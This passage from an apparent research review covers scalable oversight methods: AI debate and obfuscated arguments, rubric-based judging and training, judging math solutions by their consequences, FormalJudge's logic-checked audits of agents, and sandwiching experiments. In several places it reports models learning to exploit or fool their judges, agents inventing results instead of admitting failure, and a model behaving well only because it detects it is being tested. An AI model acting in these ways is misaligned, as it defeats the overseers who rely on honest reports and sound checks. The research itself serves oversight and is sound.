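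Extra rounds of argument helped when the judge was very weak. When Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the generator exploited the judge faster, but a rebuttal to the critique recovered much of the lost accuracy. The finding that rebuttals add little came from a test whose models weren't learning from the judge's verdicts, so the two results are compatible.

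Teaching a critic to persuade the judge of the truth was harder. In one experiment, the critic improved only slowly when its reward depended on whether the judge reached the correct verdict. The same model quickly learned to classify solutions when that was its only task. As in OpenAI's experiment, a model that could identify a wrong answer couldn't necessarily show why it was wrong.

### Errors that neither side can find

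Debate also has a theoretical weakness, which Barnes and Christiano (2020) call the obfuscated arguments problem. In *Debate update*, they ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that was certainly flawed but whose flaw nobody could find.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians can prove isn't prime without knowing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater picks a number *X* below the square root and makes two claims: there is no prime factor below *X*, and none between *X* and the square root. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to make progress on factoring the number to know which.

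Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, but less obvious versions worked in their physics debates. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random will miss the error 90% of the time. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical, because nearly every step the judge checks is correct in both.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate as a solution. The prover divides its argument into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator can give both claims a probability of one half. The prover doesn't know which of them is true either, so it can't expect to gain by challenging the estimate,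 and it can no longer win just because its opponent can't locate the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power than the prover has. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only if its argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. (An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and fixed the error.)

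Requiring stability makes the protocol reject some sound arguments in order to avoid accepting obfuscated ones. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all true and all necessary, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, these estimates imply that the whole argument holds with probability only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover gains little by challenging a single step, since each estimate is off by only one percentage point. Long proofs often depend on every step in this way.

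The proof assumes that both models play well, which training may not achieve. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to play the game on reading-comprehension questions. The models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and this kind of training rather than the models' size, but an experiment with such small models can't rule out size as the cause.

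### Would critics help with open-ended work?

A critic could well help a judge assess an essay or a research plan. A plan may depend on an assumption that the judge didn't notice, and checking that assumption may be easier than finding it. In one respect, open-ended work may suit critics better than the mathematics problems in DeepMind's experiment. The judge in that experiment had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so even after the critic exposed a bad step, the judge might still have to solve the problem. If the task is to grade the reasoning, a bad step is itself a reason to lower the grade.

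The main problem is that false objections are harder to dismiss when no calculation can refute them. DeepMind's critic learned to object to ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and sometimes earned part of the reward for it. An essay question is usually far more ambiguous than a mathematics problem, so a critic could nearly always find something to object to.

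Ambiguous tasks can make a judge appear wrong even in programming, as an early experiment by Elasky and colleagues shows. On the benchmark BigCodeBench, judges who read a debate accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The team later found problems in 57% of the benchmark's tasks. One task asked for a series covering every day in a date range, including both ends. For January 1 to 10, that means ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them, which counted as an error. The team could discover this because each task had a written specification to compare with its tests.

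It's also hard to check in advance whether a critic will be useful. Elasky and colleagues' first condition is that the critic classifies answers better than the judge, and measuring that requires correct labels. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest substituting a stronger LLM judge for ground truth. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, a generator trained against smaller judges learned to fool a stronger model too.

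Theoretical results on debate also depend on reliable judgments. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proofs, a debate ends with simple claims that a person can judge, and those judgments define correctness. A debate about a voting system might end with the question of whether a certain property matters for fairness. If experts disagree about that, dividing the argument into smaller claims only shows where they disagree.

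Expert ratings would allow a more direct test. Researchers could have a weak judge rate the arguments in LMCA, show it a stronger model's criticism of each one, and see whether its new ratings are closer to the experts'. They could then repeat the test with critics trained to mislead the judge.

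## What can stand in for a known answer?

A critic gives the judge more information, but the judge still has to decide who is right. Researchers have therefore looked for a firmer basis for verdicts when there is no reference answer. In school mathematics, a judge can commit to its own answer first, and in formal mathematics, a proof checker can verify the proof, but most open-ended work allows neither. The main substitutes are a list of criteria, a test of whether a solution helps with related problems, a translation into logic, and a trial in which experts check the result afterward. Each has had some success in experiments, but somebody still has to supply the criteria, the related problems, the rules or the experts.

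### How a rubric works

A rubric replaces the question "How good is this answer?" with several narrower ones. For *RubricBench* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had annotators write rubrics for 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one answer. Each rubric had 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions, each covering a single requirement. The annotators saw only the user's request, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to an answer they liked. They had to infer some requirements. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user mentions neither.

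The judge answers each question, and a formula combines the results. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a common version:

score = Σ *wₖ* · *sₖ* / Σ *wₖ*,

where *sₖ* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 otherwise, and *wₖ* is the criterion's weight. Suppose rest breaks have a weight of 5, accessible routes 3 and a map 2. A tour with rest breaks and a map but a steep staircase scores 0.7.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric to train models to write stories, without human ratings or a stronger judge. The main model, Qwen3-4B, wrote eight stories for each prompt. A frozen copy of the model then compared the stories in pairs, one criterion at a time. A story's reward on each criterion was the share of the other seven stories it beat.

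The rubric has 13 criteria, starting with whether the story follows the prompt and ending with originality. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the others share the rest equally, so at step 250 the third criterion has half the weight and the first two have a quarter each. Motwani and colleagues chose this interval after training models on one criterion at a time. The models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

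Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The table separates the effect of comparing pairs from the effect of adding the criteria gradually. For stories, it shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the original's. For health advice, it shows the improvement on HealthBench, a test with its own rubrics. All figures are percentages.

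| Reward | Stories: win rate | Health advice: improvement |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once, absolute scores | 57.5 | 8.3 |
| All criteria at once, pairwise comparison | 69.6 | – |
| Criteria added gradually, absolute scores | 55.7 | 13.4 |
| Criteria added gradually, pairwise comparison | 73.9 | 14.6 |

Most of the gain on stories came from pairwise comparison, while most of the gain on health advice came from adding the criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to score without a comparison. The order of the story criteria didn't seem to matter, since three random orders did at least as well as the planned one.

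The annotators compared the trained model only with the original model. The evidence that this method beats an ordinary rubric therefore comes from LLM judges, which might share some of the training judge's preferences.

### Is checking easier in creative work?

The method relies on the model being better at recognizing a good story than at writing one. Motwani and colleagues argue that a writer has to search through a vast number of possible stories, while a reader only has to assess one. Originality makes the search harder, because the writer must depart from familiar stories without losing quality. Anyone who can recognize a good story could in principle produce one by writing many and keeping the best, so the two tasks differ in how much searching they require.

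To test this, they had Qwen3 models write several stories and pick the best by comparing every pair. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time, even when the model chose from only two. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one. For a choice between two stories,

average gain in quality = μ · ν,

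where μ is the average difference in quality between two stories. The other factor, ν, is how far the judge beats chance at picking the better one, with larger differences in quality counting for more. If two stories differ by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 65% of the time whatever the difference, the gain is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.

A positive gain falls far short of showing that checking is easier than producing, because a model that picked the better of two bad stories 51% of the time would also have one. The experiment does show that the model's preferences contain a useful training signal, at least if GPT-5.2 is a fair judge of quality. But the gain can disappear during training. Motwani and colleagues note that μ falls to zero if all the stories become equally good or bad, and that ν turns negative if the generator learns to exploit the judge's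 mistakes.

### Who chooses the criteria?

The main objection to rubrics is that they move the judgment into the choice of criteria. Motwani and colleagues wrote their story criteria by hand, including one that a story should avoid "moralizing conclusions". Aesop's fables would score poorly on this criterion because they end with morals. If a criterion doesn't suit the genre, a judge could apply it perfectly and still be wrong about which story is better.

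Language models aren't yet good at choosing their own criteria. A typical prompt, reprinted in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), has the judge read only the request, outline a strong answer and its likely failings, and then write 4 to 7 questions. On RubricBench, judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with their own. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, model-written rubrics tend to focus on format and length and neglect things like whether a task is feasible or safe.

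Zhang and colleagues deliberately made RubricBench hard by favoring pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini was right only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The gap might be smaller on ordinary answers. Some of the advantage of human rubrics could also come from shared taste, since people decided which answers were better.

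A rubric can also leave out the ways an answer can go wrong. This may explain why training with rubrics made medical answers more complete but less accurate in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. In a sample of the study's rubrics, about 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. It's easy to list facts an answer should mention but impossible to list every false statement it might contain.

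Better criteria would help. The health rubric in *Rubric Curriculum RL* starts with factual correctness, harmful advice and invented details. But a judge can assess factual correctness only if it knows, for example, whether a dose is right, so the rubric doesn't remove the need for a known answer.

Even clear criteria need a capable judge. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that a weak judge couldn't tell expert writing from a model's, even with a rubric. In about a third of the cases where the judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study wrongly counted a criterion as met, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them. Splitting such criteria, as the RubricBench annotators did, should prevent some of these errors.

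*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which shares its main title with the study by Zheng and colleagues, found that the text of a rubric alone predicts a judge's verdicts better than chance. The wording of a rubric therefore needs testing. The finding doesn't prove that judges ignore the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

Researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits some criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training. When Motwani and colleagues tried random omission on stories, the win rate was 65.7%, compared with 57.5% for an ordinary rubric and 73.9% for their own method. None of these methods can establish that the criteria are the right ones.

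For disputed questions, applying a rubric's hardest criterion may be as difficult as answering the original question. The experts who rated arguments for LMCA used a detailed rubric, but one of its criteria was how far a critique refutes its target. A judge that can't assess whether an argument works will have the same trouble applying that criterion.

### Judging a solution by its consequences

Striking out both sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but the same method turns 26/64 into 2/4, which is wrong. So one can test a solution by using its method on a different problem with a known answer. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to research-level mathematics in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*.

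Their method starts with a hard problem, several candidate solutions, and one or two related problems with known answers. A language model reads the hard problem and one of the candidate solutions, and then tries to solve a related problem. It does this many times, and the candidate's score is

*U* = share of attempts at the related problems that are correct.

The researchers repeat this for every candidate and treat the highest-scoring one as the most likely to be right. The model never outputs a judgment of any candidate.

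One of the problems is to find a number associated with the symmetry group *D*₈. A correct solution shows that this number counts the group's left cells, which are certain subsets of it, and gives 11,504. A wrong solution counts the group's irreducible representations instead and gives 170. One of the related problems is to find the corresponding number for another group, *E*₇. A model that copies the wrong solution will probably count irreducible representations again and fail to get the known answer.

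The test set had 70 problems written by mathematics faculty, each with an expert's solution and nine solutions by language models, four of them correct. The same four models acted as ordinary judges, scoring each solution from 1 to 10, and also solved the related problems. Both methods used 64 runs. The table shows, in percent, how often the top-scoring solution was correct and how often the expert's solution scored higher than the average wrong one.

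| Model | Top choice correct: judge | Top choice correct: consequences | Expert ahead: judge | Expert ahead: consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.21 | 76.27 | 48.57 | 82.86 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.13 | 74.59 | 52.86 | 74.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.59 | 73.42 | 67.14 | 81.43 |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.30 | 75.79 | 47.14 | 85.71 |

GPT-OSS-120B's gain of 9 points is only about six of the 70 problems, so it could be partly luck. But all four models did better with the new method, and the gains on the experts' solutions were much larger. Son and colleagues think ordinary judges underrate the experts because their solutions are often short and informal, but a terse solution can still teach a model the right method.

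The method's advantage over ordinary judging was greatest on problems the models could hardly ever solve themselves, which makes it promising for scalable oversight. Ordinary judging was better on easier competition problems, where GPT-OSS-20B's top choice was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% using the new method. This is probably because the model could often solve the related problems whichever solution it had read, which made the scores less informative. The scores are also uninformative if the related problems are so hard that the model fails every time.

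A high score also doesn't prove that a solution is correct. A solution with a sound method and an arithmetic slip in its last line could still teach the method well, and a correct solution that relies on a trick specific to one problem might teach nothing useful.

The biggest practical obstacle is finding related problems with known answers. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each package of a problem, its variants and their solutions. They also tried variants written by Gemini 3 Pro and kept those on which three leading models agreed on the answer. The method again beat ordinary judging by a wide margin, but an LLM judge had decided which candidate solutions were correct, so the result is weak evidence.

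Son and colleagues tested only mathematics. Something similar might work in ethics, where a principle could be applied to cases people agree on. However, a principle can give the accepted verdict in every easy case and still be wrong about the disputed one, and people may disagree about whether the cases are alike.

### Translating a judgment into logic

In *FormalJudge* (2026), Zhou, Sheng and colleagues divide the judge's work between a language model and a logic solver. They use it to check AI agents, such as one that books travel, against a user's instructions. It works in four steps:

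1. A language model breaks the instructions into simple facts to look up.
2. A program reads what it can from the agent's log, and the language model extracts the rest.
3. The language model writes the rules in Dafny, a language for stating conditions that a computer can prove.
4. A solver called Z3 checks whether the facts satisfy every rule.

In the paper's example, a user has $800 for a trip to Paris and wants the hotel stay to start on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay that starts on March 15. The $750 total is within budget, but the hotel stay starts a day too early, so the solver rejects the trip. A language model reading the whole log might have overlooked the date.

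The table shows average accuracy across seven agents, calculated from the published figures. Every row used Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model. In the second row, the model could also write and run Python code to check the rules.

| Method | Safety (Agent-SafetyBench) | Following instructions (VitaBench) | Deception (Deceivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLM judge | 59.9 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| LLM judge with Python | 66.4 | 69.8 | 74.7 |
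| FormalJudge | 76.2 | 74.8 | 93.7 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 16.6 points over an ordinary judge, although these figures give 17.7. The largest gains were on deception, which includes agents inventing results instead of admitting failure. With FormalJudge, even Qwen2.5-7B detected deception by a 72-billion-parameter agent more than 90% of the time, whereas ordinary judges got worse as the agents got larger.

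These accuracies measure agreement with a panel of language models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each judged every log three times, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer. Although Opus 4.5 was on the panel, as an ordinary judge it agreed with the panel only about 60% to 66% of the time. The panel had full access to the logs, so differences in information or prompts may explain some of the apparent gain.

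The solver makes no logical mistakes, but it depends on the language model for its facts and rules. If a verdict depends on ten facts and the model independently gets each one right 95% of the time, all ten will be right about 60% of the time. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the steps in which the model supplies these facts and rules.

The Paris example contains a translation error. The user wants the hotel booking to start on the day of arrival, but the formal rule only requires it to start no earlier than that day. A booking that starts on March 18 would pass, leaving the traveler without a room for two nights. The solver can't detect this error, just as Lean can't detect that a valid proof is of the wrong theorem.

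There is no obvious way to translate the strength of a critique or the fairness of a voting system into formal terms for a solver, as there is for dates and prices. A language model could still judge whether a premise is plausible and pass its yes or no to the solver, but the solver would then only be combining the model's opinions.

Translating the argument about Aunt Dahlia into logic loses the point in dispute, which is whether the premise that all her beliefs are true is already a moral claim. A solver could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but nobody disputes that, and a formula that states the premise doesn't settle whether it is a moral claim.

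### Sandwiching

Rubrics, related problems and formal rules all need testing before anyone relies on them. Sandwiching is one way to test them while experts can still tell whether the supervision worked. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), using medical advice as an example. GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, had been trained on far more text about illness than most people have read, but it didn't reliably use this information to help them. The test was whether people with no medical training could get good advice from it without consulting a doctor.

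In the full version described by Bowman and colleagues, the non-experts stop when they are convinced that the model does the task well. The experts then compare the results with what the model does under their own supervision. The researchers can improve the method and repeat the experiment, aiming to find one that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be there to correct it later.

If the experts' knowledge gets into the instructions or the training data, the experiment no longer shows what non-experts could achieve alone. Researchers can also turn capable people into non-experts by giving them too little time. Bowman and colleagues did this with QuALITY, a reading test, by giving participants five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Their other test was MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The table shows accuracy in percent.

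| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The results for people, with and without the model, come from 100 questions per condition and four participants per test. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant, who had beaten the model without help, from each test. The exclusion was necessary to keep the model between the non-experts and the experts in ability, but it also made it harder to notice when the model doesn't help.

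The most useful result for oversight is how often people were wrong when they felt sure. When the combined vote on an MMLU question had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted false claims by the model because they sounded plausible. Without the answer key, the participants would have had no reason to doubt their most confident answers.

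The experiment was easier than real oversight in one important way, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. They learned, for example, to ask about each option separately and to request quotations from the story. They also found the model less reliable on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message. A more recent study, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), is closer to practical work because non-experts supervise a model that writes software requirements.

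### Beyond the experts

A method that passes a sandwiching test might still fail once models are better than every expert. Cotra is unsure what supervision would look like at that point, but she starts by assuming that a method has a good chance of continuing to work if it helps less capable people match more capable ones. She would presumably have more confidence in a method that had worked in several fields without using the experts' knowledge.

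This assumption is reasonable as a starting point, but no sandwiching experiment can confirm it. The model in the experiment is weaker than the experts, so they can find its mistakes. A stronger model could make mistakes that no person would recognize, and the non-experts' method might have worked only because the weaker model's mistakes were fairly easy to expose. Researchers could test part of the assumption by developing a method with beginners as the non-experts and students as the experts, then trying it unchanged with students and professors in those roles. Success would show that the method still works after one increase in difficulty, but not that it would work after another.

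A model might also behave well during the experiment because it has worked out that people are testing it. Cotra acknowledges that sandwiching doesn't directly address this risk, but she hopes researchers would come across milder versions of this behavior and learn from them.

Experts may also disagree about the right answer. One commenter on Cotra's proposal pointed out that people largely agree on what counts as good medical advice, but not on the standards for what is morally good. If experts on voting systems disagreed about approval voting, the experiment's result would depend on which expert did the checking.
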